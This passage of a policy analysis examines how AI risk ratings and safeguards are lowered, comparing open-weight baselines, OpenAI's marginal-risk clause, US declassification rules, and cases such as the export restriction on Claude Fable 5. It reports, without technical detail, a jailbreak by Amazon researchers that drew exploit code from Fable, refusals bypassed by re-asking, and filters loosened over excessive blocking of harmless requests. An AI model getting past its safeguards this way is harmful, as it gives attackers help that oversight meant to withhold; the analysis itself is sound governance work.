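Comparable quality is the hardest of the four criteria to establish for AI. Quantity is much easier, because people can copy open weights without limit and the remaining constraint is computing power. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, while the closed models they were compared against cost $85.

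Equal benchmark scores are weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by about four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. One possible explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

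AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. The model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. An attacker who needs the whole operation would notice the gap between the two models, but much of it wouldn't show up in a test of isolated skills. AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has few tests of that kind, and notes that more work to elicit GLM-5.2's abilities might have raised its scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models, but thought it was probably the best open-weight model when it was released.

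Underestimating the open-weight model is the safer mistake, as it was in the gpt-oss comparison. If testers overestimate it, perhaps because it was trained on the test questions, the developer relaxes safeguards that were working. A developer arguing for relaxation should therefore rely on private tests and end-to-end tasks, even if these make the open-weight model look weaker.

Direct demonstrations are even better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. That is strong evidence that anyone with the money can get this kind of help. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws without a published fix to show it where to look, which is what earned GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating.

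### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

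The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work reasonably well between two closed models. If a competitor blocked 90% of dangerous requests, OpenAI would have to block more. But OpenAI would have to do very little if the competitor's model were open-weight, because users can remove most of that model's safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again, so a filter that stopped one dangerous request in ten would be more protective than those refusals.

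The decision therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. Unlike Part 768, the clause doesn't specify what evidence would establish comparable quality, call for outside review, or provide for reopening the decision if the other model turns out to be weaker than it looked. Like the export rules, it requires a system from another developer, so OpenAI could not cite its own open-weight releases. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the other model meets its High threshold, which means testing that model as carefully as its own.

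The clause covers only safeguards, and availability weakens the case for some of them more than others. If an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, so there is less reason to spend heavily on protecting the weights. With monitoring, the developer can still stop some users and see what they are attempting, which nobody can do for a model running on a private machine.

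### Moving and fixed baselines

Marginal risk depends on the date of the comparison. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gave GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, a score of 162. The leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160. A panel comparing GPT-5.5 with the best open-weight model would have found a much larger gap in April than in October, although GPT-5.5 had not changed. If the panel then approved a slightly stronger model because it added little to GLM-5.3, and the developer published its weights, that model would become the baseline for the next decision. The comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was one such step, and the paper reporting it warned that a series of them could reach the High level.

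The computer threshold rose in a similar way. Each revision responded to the machines then on sale, some of which were on sale because of earlier revisions. Congress required the executive branch to assess the cumulative effect of technology exports every year, but GAO found in 2002 that the Defense Department had not completed those assessments.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, avoids the drift. OpenAI also uses such a baseline to choose which dangers to track. The harm must be one that people could not cause without frontier AI, using existing tools "(e.g., available as of 2021)".

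A fixed baseline has drawbacks. As AI spreads, a comparison with 2021 becomes less useful for judging what restricting one model would achieve. A model could keep a High rating for a decade even if every phone offered the same help. The baseline is also becoming harder to reproduce, because trial volunteers now have years of experience with AI and the web contains a lot of AI-written text. OpenAI does not use a fixed baseline for every risk category, since its cybersecurity thresholds have no reference year.

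A fixed baseline is better for classifying a model, because the classification should not change when a competitor publishes something. A current baseline is better for choosing safeguards, because their value depends on what people could do without the model. Keeping both figures would show whether a developer had relaxed its safeguards because the world had become more dangerous or because its model was safer than it had thought.

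### The cost of controls that no longer work

One argument against this caution is that an ineffective control still harms legitimate users. The encryption rules left ordinary customers with keys that a private group could break, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could find it elsewhere. AI safeguards may cause similar harm when they block a security researcher while an attacker switches to an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

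Supporters of open models also point to users whom closed models serve badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on a phone with no signal to diagnose cassava disease. But that model is small enough to fit on the phone, and nothing suggests that it would receive a high rating. To measure how much a dangerous capability classification burdens legitimate users, a developer would have to count the legitimate work that the safeguards for that capability prevent.

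Events in the autumn of 2026 roughly tested whether restricting such models had been worth it. In early October, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, citing as evidence that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. By the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

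Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is conclusive. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the two may not have been equivalent. A month is also a short time for attackers to learn a new tool, and a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. The episode does show that an argument from the absence of harm can weaken quickly when someone makes it soon after a release.

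Safeguards on a closed model can also be useful even if they only delay attackers. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the lag in cybersecurity is six months, restricting a new model gives defenders about six months to find and repair flaws. The restriction is still useful during that time even if an open-weight model will probably catch up soon. A developer that relaxed it because of that forecast would repeat the mistake officials made in 2002, when they decontrolled computers to match foreign servers that most of the companies they named weren't making.

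When an equivalent alternative is already available, the export rules suggest a narrower first step than general relaxation. The Secretary can approve one refused sale while the control stays in place for everyone else. A developer could likewise lift particular restrictions for verified defenders on tasks where testers have shown that an open-weight model already gives attackers the same help, and keep the restrictions on tasks where its own model would still give more.

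## How governments declassify secret information

The United States uses two opposite defaults for declassifying information. Most national security secrets lose their protection after a set number of years unless an agency justifies keeping them secret, but nuclear weapons information stays secret until an official decides to release it.

### How ordinary secrets expire

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most US government secrets. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* introduced new appeal procedures under it. The office, part of the National Archives, oversees secrecy rules across the government.

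Officials may make information secret only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. They also set a date or event for declassification, usually no more than 10 years away and rarely more than 25. If the reason for secrecy disappears sooner, the agency must declassify the information then.

That duty is hard to carry out if nobody recorded the reason. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the oversight office examined nine guides that tell staff what to keep secret and found faults in eight. One didn't properly specify dates or events for declassification. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. Precautionary AI ratings also tend to lack a specific recorded reason.

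Classified US records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can seek exemptions for information that would expose human sources or usable intelligence methods, help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, or weaken US codes or advanced weapons. They can also seek exemptions for war plans still in effect, current emergency plans and infrastructure weaknesses, information that would seriously harm foreign relations or make it harder to protect the President and other officials, and anything that a statute or treaty requires to stay secret.

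An interagency panel must approve each agency's exemptions from automatic declassification. The oversight office's *Agencies Eligible to Receive Referrals from Automatic Declassification* (2026) lists the exemptions in effect on 3 August 2026 for records reaching 25, 50 and 75 years. At 50 years, the only standing exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and an agency must make a special case to exempt anything else. Automatic declassification therefore includes a lasting exception for knowledge that could help cause mass deaths.

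Anyone can also ask an agency to review a particular secret document. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can appeal, eventually to the same panel. Congress sometimes intervenes too, as when it passed a law directing the intelligence agencies to declassify information about the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

### How often the appeals panel overrules agencies

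The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. It decides by majority vote. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the 2009 order ended the veto that intelligence agencies had held over the panel's decisions since 2003.

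The panel has often disagreed with the agencies. Between 1996 and the end of the 2015 fiscal year, it reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released additional text from over 1,800 of them, including 694 that it released in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The share of documents from which it released more text has varied, from 83% of the first 151 it decided, according to early figures from the Information Security Oversight Office, to 64% of the first 1,195, according to FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. The panel's own figures, in a presentation by ISCAP (2019), work out to 77% of 145 documents in the 2018 fiscal year and 53% of 88 in 2019.

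These figures cover only the refusals that requesters chose to challenge, so they are not error rates for government secrets in general. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. Still, the panel found that agencies had withheld too much in most of the documents it examined. Officials probably withhold too much partly because they risk blame for releasing a damaging secret but rarely suffer for keeping a harmless one.

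The panel is also very slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in the 2010 fiscal year to 1,286 in 2019, when it received 60 new appeals and decided 24. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years, so many of the documents would reach their automatic declassification date first. According to LLRX, the panel has no deadlines and gives no written reasons, and agencies don't treat its decisions as precedents. An agency can therefore lose an appeal and keep withholding similar documents. The oversight office's *Appeal Procedures for the ISCAP* (2026) now includes rules for sending cases back to agencies, but it is too early to know whether they will shorten the backlog.

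### Nuclear information has no expiry date

The Atomic Energy Act, rather than the executive order, governs nuclear weapons information, under the name Restricted Data. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Energy Department decides what belongs in it by weighing seven criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (10 CFR Part 1045).

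| Question about the information | "Yes" favours |
|---|---|
| Is it so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that keeping it secret would damage the credibility of the secrecy rules? | Release |
| Would publication help others develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger US weapons? | Secrecy |
| Would it significantly help potential adversaries build or improve nuclear weapons, produce the materials, or make other military use of nuclear energy? | Secrecy |
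| Would it help terrorists develop a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear materials, or use them in an attack? | Secrecy |
| Would publication harm US foreign relations? | Secrecy |
| Would publication benefit the public, for instance through debate, education or economic growth? | Release |
| Would publication make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public? | Release |

The regulation sets starting points but gives no formula for weighing the answers. Officials presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, even for retired weapons, and that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are not. They may not use secrecy to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Anyone may propose in writing that the department declassify something.

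The same criteria govern decisions to make information secret and to release it later, but different officials make each decision. The first official is not allowed to impose secrecy if there is significant doubt that it is needed. AI developers do the opposite when they give a model a high rating because they can't rule out a capability. The regulation has no similar rule that doubt should end secrecy for information that is already secret, so old nuclear information stays protected until the second official acts.

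Even after a nuclear subject is declassified, the Code of Federal Regulations lets officials classify new information in it, unless that information has already spread widely in the open literature. An AI downgrade needs a similar rule for abilities that new elicitation methods reveal.

The fact that information has already been published elsewhere counts in favour of releasing it, but this is only one of the seven criteria. The Department of Energy (1999) explained to Congress that adversaries value official documents more than other sources, because authentic information gives them confidence in a design they haven't tested. A capable AI model could help them in a similar way by identifying which of several conflicting published instructions is correct, so a developer can't justify a lower classification only by showing that the facts are public.

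### When harmless pieces add up

A military unit's fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and hotel bookings might each look trivial, but together they could reveal when it will deploy. The 2009 order therefore lets officials make a compilation secret even if each item is public. The combination must reveal a connection that the separate items don't, and disclosing that connection must be damaging enough to justify secrecy. The Department of Energy likewise warned that intelligence services can combine small pieces of information from nuclear documents into a fuller picture.

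Without those conditions, officials could use the argument to keep almost anything secret, since any fact might reveal something when combined with others. An official has to identify what the combination reveals.

AI tests have a similar problem, because reassuring scores on separate steps, such as planning an experiment and diagnosing failures, don't show how much a model helps with the whole sequence. A developer should therefore test the complete task before lowering a rating. Someone who opposes the downgrade should likewise have to say which combination is dangerous and what it adds, because "it might be useful to someone" is true of every model.

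### Nuclear secrets on the open shelves

In 1995, an executive order introduced automatic declassification for records that were 25 years old. Over the next decade, agencies declassified more than a billion pages, almost four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Some of the files contained nuclear information that agency reviewers had missed, even though much of it was properly marked.

Congress responded in October 1998 with a law requiring a plan for page-by-page review of records awaiting declassification, unless they were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. The National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* gives the text. The Energy Department also searched files that were already public. In its first report, which covered about 948,000 pages, the department identified nuclear secrets in documents totalling about 14,890 pages. The secrets included results of weapons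 tests, design information, and the yields and storage sites of particular weapons.

Some of this was still dangerous despite its age. The department pointed out that older weapons are often simpler, so a country or terrorist group with enough material could build one more easily than a modern weapon, and it would be more likely to work. An old AI model could likewise become more useful to an attacker if its weights were public, because it might run and retrain on cheaper equipment than the newest models need.

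The department found only one case with compelling evidence that someone had obtained and used the information, which concerned where the United States had deployed weapons in the early 1950s. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government that copied a weapon design would be unlikely to announce it.

The mistakes were concentrated in a few collections. The Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) covered about 52 million more pages and found 25 documents containing nuclear secrets, with about 40 secret pages in total. The documents had been public for one to four years.

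By August 2006, the Department of Energy had spent nearly $22 million reviewing 204 million pages, or about $3,300 for each page withdrawn (Aftergood, 2006, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*). William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that had obtained the figures, thought retrieving weapon designs was understandable. But he argued that better guidelines would have let reviewers concentrate on sensitive information instead of removing documents with little or none. A later search of more than 2.5 million pages found only nine that should have stayed secret, an error rate that FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* suggests may be acceptable.

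Spending $3,300 a page would be good value if it kept a hostile state from fixing a faulty design, but poor value if it only hid an abandoned storage site. The uneven results support Burr's case for a targeted search. AI developers rechecking earlier downgrades would probably also learn more by starting with models that were near a threshold or tested with outdated methods than by rechecking every model equally.

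### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

Agencies also took back records that should have stayed public. In December 2005, the historian Matthew Aid complained to the Information Security Oversight Office that documents had disappeared from the National Archives, and the office investigated. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that agencies and the Archives had withdrawn at least 25,315 public records in ten efforts since 1999.

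Auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They judged that 64% contained information that clearly still met the standards for secrecy, 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12% were questionable. A record counted as properly withdrawn if any part of it met the standards.

| Effort | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Proper | Questionable | Clearly improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
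| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Archives staff, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The overall percentages are skewed because the sample underrepresents the Air Force, which accounted for about 80% of the records withdrawn in these five efforts but only 30% of the sample. Weighting each effort by its size gives about 71% proper, 17% questionable and 12% clearly improper, so the share of clear mistakes was probably about half the unweighted figure. The emergency agency's 100% also reflects a breach of procedure, because the rules at the time forbade reclassifying records after a proper release, whatever they contained.

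Some of the other mistakes are harder to excuse. The CIA withdrew records that had never been secret, to disguise which documents it was trying to protect. It also withdrew many records only because a CIA official was listed as having received a copy. Sometimes withdrawing a document did little good because it had already appeared elsewhere, and the withdrawal could draw attention to the information the agency wanted to hide.

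Under the 2009 order, an agency head may reclassify properly released information only to prevent significant and demonstrable damage, and only if the agency can reasonably recover it without attracting undue attention. An AI model whose weights are on thousands of private computers would fail the recovery condition.

### Which default suits which AI rating

Automatic declassification relies on most secrets losing value with age. Sources die, war plans go out of date, and advanced equipment becomes ordinary. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the designers of the 1995 system accepted that some records would be declassified by mistake, partly because their age would often limit the damage.

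As an AI model ages, its marginal risk tends to fall because other models catch up, but people also tend to learn how to get more out of it. Time alone is therefore a weaker reason to lower a model's rating than to release an old diplomatic cable.

Automatic declassification corrects government agencies' habit of keeping too much secret. AI companies have more reason than agencies to relax protection early, because they pay for their own safeguards. If a high rating expired unless someone renewed it, a company could get a downgrade by not investigating.

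Even so, automatic expiry suits many precautionary ratings. The developer has not found the dangerous capability and is usually best placed to fund research that could resolve the doubt. A deadline gives it a reason to do so. The right to request a review is a poor substitute, as the appeals panel's backlog shows. Automatic expiry makes most sense for a closed model in an area where misuse is quickly visible, because the developer can restore the safeguards if the decision proves wrong.

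The main objection to letting ratings expire automatically is that uncertainty about a model doesn't shrink just because a deadline arrives, and better elicitation may increase it. Someone other than the developer should therefore be able to renew a rating, much as an interagency panel approves exemptions from automatic declassification. Renewal should be easier to justify for biological weapons than for lesser harms, since governments keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction secret for longer than most other information.

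A rating based on demonstrated capability better suits the nuclear default, under which information stays classified until someone justifies releasing it. GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating is based on exploits that worked, and that evidence would be no weaker in ten years. Withdrawing the model from sale wouldn't make its weights less capable either, just as retiring a nuclear weapon doesn't make its design safe to publish. However, controls can outlast their purpose, because the people who would benefit from relaxing them may lack the information to argue for it. The nuclear rules partly address this by letting outsiders propose declassification and by forbidding secrecy that merely restrains competition.

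The nuclear default also suits a precautionary rating if the developer intends to publish the weights, because published weights, like released information, can't be taken back. The Archives could remove the 25 nuclear documents from its shelves, but it couldn't retrieve any copies readers had made.

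## Cases in which an AI rating or restriction was lowered

AI companies and the US government have lowered several ratings and restrictions. None of the decisions in the table was based on published evidence that a model lacked a dangerous capability.

| Case | What became less strict | Who decided | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, April 2025 | OpenAI stopped rating models for it | OpenAI | Changed rules |
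| GPT-5, autumn 2025 | Its biological rating, according to press reports | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2026 | It probably became harder to cross | Anthropic | Changed rules |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A US export restriction | Commerce Department | Safeguards and company promises |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A limit on who could use it | OpenAI, working with the US government | None stated |
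| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | Its biology filters | Anthropic | Too many harmless requests blocked |

### The reported downgrade of GPT-5

GPT-5 is the only case here in which a developer reportedly lowered the rating of a particular model, and it is the hardest to check. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating the previous autumn. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Journal's article, OpenAI had flagged the model internally as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. After the release, employees kept finding problematic answers, including step-by-step guides that they thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals might block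 health researchers.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Specialists in biology and terrorism later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and OpenAI banned the users. OpenAI said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and refers credible threats to the police. In the replies Pearl describes, it did not confirm, deny or explain a lower rating.

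OpenAI's documents don't clearly show a downgrade. At launch in August 2025, OpenAI gave the precautionary High rating to gpt-5-thinking, but not to gpt-5-main, the faster model that answered most questions. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025), OpenAI said it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early 2026, as High in biology, "like other recent models".

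OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) calls GPT-5.5 Instant the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to be treated as High in biology. Yet the November card covered both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking and made no exception for either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gives no biological rating.

OpenAI may have stopped treating its Instant models as High after 12 November, which would fit the Journal's report of an autumn downgrade. Or the November card may have been loosely worded, and the earlier Instant models may never have had the rating. OpenAI may also have lowered the rating of the original GPT-5 while keeping its successors at High, or the Journal's sources may have meant an internal risk rating separate from the framework. The public documents don't show which of these happened. OpenAI's description of "other recent models" is evidence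 against a general downgrade, but not against one limited to a single older or faster model. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, found the precautionary wording still on the GPT-5 card's page in September 2026, but this is weak evidence because companies have little reason to rewrite an old model's card.

The answers that staff found would not have supported a downgrade. They show that the safeguards sometimes failed, and the accurate ones show that the model had at least some dangerous knowledge. But the answers don't prove that GPT-5 met the High threshold, because most poisonings fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An accurate answer may also add little to what a person could read elsewhere, and Pearl suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than AI models.

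An uplift trial could have tested that suspicion, and a convincing result might have justified a lower rating. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI having such a result. The executives' reported concern about health researchers is a reason to make the filters more precise, but it isn't evidence about what the model can do.

OpenAI's later decisions make it harder to see what could have lowered the rating of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High even though the model exceeded only two of four expert baselines in biology, one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It also based the model's cybersecurity rating on tests at the highest reasoning setting, although ordinary users get a low one. By that standard, a few low scores would not be enough for a downgrade.

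### The export restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release.

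On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

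Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it can privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. As the legal basis, it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

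Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either provision covers ordinary use of Fable. Someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code, and the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The letter also restricted all foreign nationals, although the cited rule concerns only certain countries. Commerce could not use a listed category for model weights instead, because it had rescinded the 2025 rule that would have created one.

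Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In fuller tests later, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

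This marginal-risk argument is a good one for the jailbreak, but the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. The tests therefore don't show that Fable's underlying capability was available elsewhere, and Anthropic did not claim that they did.

### Why the government lifted the restriction

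Commerce lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained restricted.

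On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he did so because Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These commitments concern the company's conduct rather than the models' capabilities.

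Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that the government's AI evaluators at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The restriction therefore ended because of safeguards and promises, without any finding that the model was less capable than officials had feared.

The evidence about the filter is limited. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 blocked attempts in a row to support that figure. It also covers only one known technique, and an attacker would try variations. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its judgement doesn't show how much the new filter improved them.

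The filter may have made little difference to what an attacker could learn, because Anthropic sends blocked Fable requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. This fits Anthropic's view that the technique was never dangerous, but it makes the filter a weak reason for ending a national security restriction.

The new filter also does not explain why Mythos could return. Officials allowed Mythos back before Fable, for a list of approved organisations, even though it has fewer safeguards. The underlying model's capability had not changed by July, so any worry about it would still have applied. If officials were instead worried about Fable's safeguards, they had less reason to restrict Mythos, which only trusted organisations could use.

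Politics may have contributed to both the restriction and its end. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over military use of its models, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restriction. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift it once the company had addressed their security concerns. An outsider can't tell how much the outcome depended on technical evidence rather than negotiation.

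In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked Commerce for the technical evaluations behind its order, the criteria for withdrawing it, and whether other available models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick's letter of 30 June set no clear standard for the future. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the letter doesn't define what would count as either. It also doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms of the commitments are not public. The ordinary export rules have faults, but they list the criteria that evidence of foreign availability must meet.

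The dispute was partly about how much a single jailbreak proves. Anthropic deliberately makes its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak may therefore get past a filter without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique did this. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover.

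Such a score would give officials a more consistent basis for restricting a model or restoring access to it. But the score would measure only the safeguards, so a low score would not support a lower capability classification.

### Looser restrictions on models still rated High

Access to a model can widen without a new rating, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June 2026, OpenAI released the model's three versions to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. It rated all three High in both cybersecurity and biology. By 9 July, OpenAI was ready for a wider release, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same ratings. OpenAI had said it would continue testing during the preview, but it didn't attribute the wider release to a new finding about capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the process wasn't quite optimal.

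This relaxes a restriction more transparently than lowering the rating would have, and OpenAI must still keep the safeguards that a High rating requires.

Anthropic made a similar change to Fable's biology filters in August because false positives were interrupting legitimate work. It reduced blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

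The 85% figure doesn't show whether the change was safe. Suppose the old filters blocked 10,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new filters would block 1,500. If Anthropic stopped blocking mainly harmless requests, those 1,500 would still include nearly all of the dangerous ones, but if it relaxed the filters indiscriminately, they would include only about 15. To find out which happened, Anthropic could run both sets of filters on positive controls, which are requests that experts have already identified as dangerous, and publish the share that each set blocks.

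### Ratings that changed because the rules did

Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o, Medium for persuasion. The April 2025 revision removed that category, so a new model as persuasive as GPT-4o would no longer receive a persuasion rating. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

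OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It planned to address persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. This reasoning has some merit, because persuasion is more likely to do harm gradually, through many small changes of opinion that nobody can trace to one conversation.

But the same feature makes misuse hard to detect after release. Someone whose views a chatbot has changed may not notice, and is unlikely to report it. OpenAI replaced a test before release with records of use, which are probably poor in this area. Its framework would have no persuasion threshold to apply even if researchers found that a new model was far more persuasive than its predecessors. Google's framework has a critical level for harmful manipulation, so two equally persuasive models could face different requirements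 depending on which company made them.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its AI research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Since version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold has been the ability to double the overall pace of AI progress.

A model can cross the old threshold but not the new one. Suppose half of AI progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power. A model that replaced every junior researcher and doubled the research staff's total output would then raise the overall pace of progress by only 50%.

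The new wording may well be better, because the main danger is that AI development speeds up beyond what people can oversee, and the pace of progress is a more direct measure of that than whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. But it is harder to apply, because testers can give a model a junior researcher's tasks before release, while its effect on the pace of progress may become clear only after months of use. The company also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model.

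Anthropic's revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons took effect two weeks before the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a developer changes a threshold shortly before a major release, readers can't tell whether a new model's rating reflects its capabilities or the new wording. Anthropic could remove that doubt by rating the model under both versions of the threshold and publishing both results. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to suit these models, and the company still treated Mythos 5 as though it had crossed the separate threshold for known weapons.

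## How a decision to downgrade can be made and reversed

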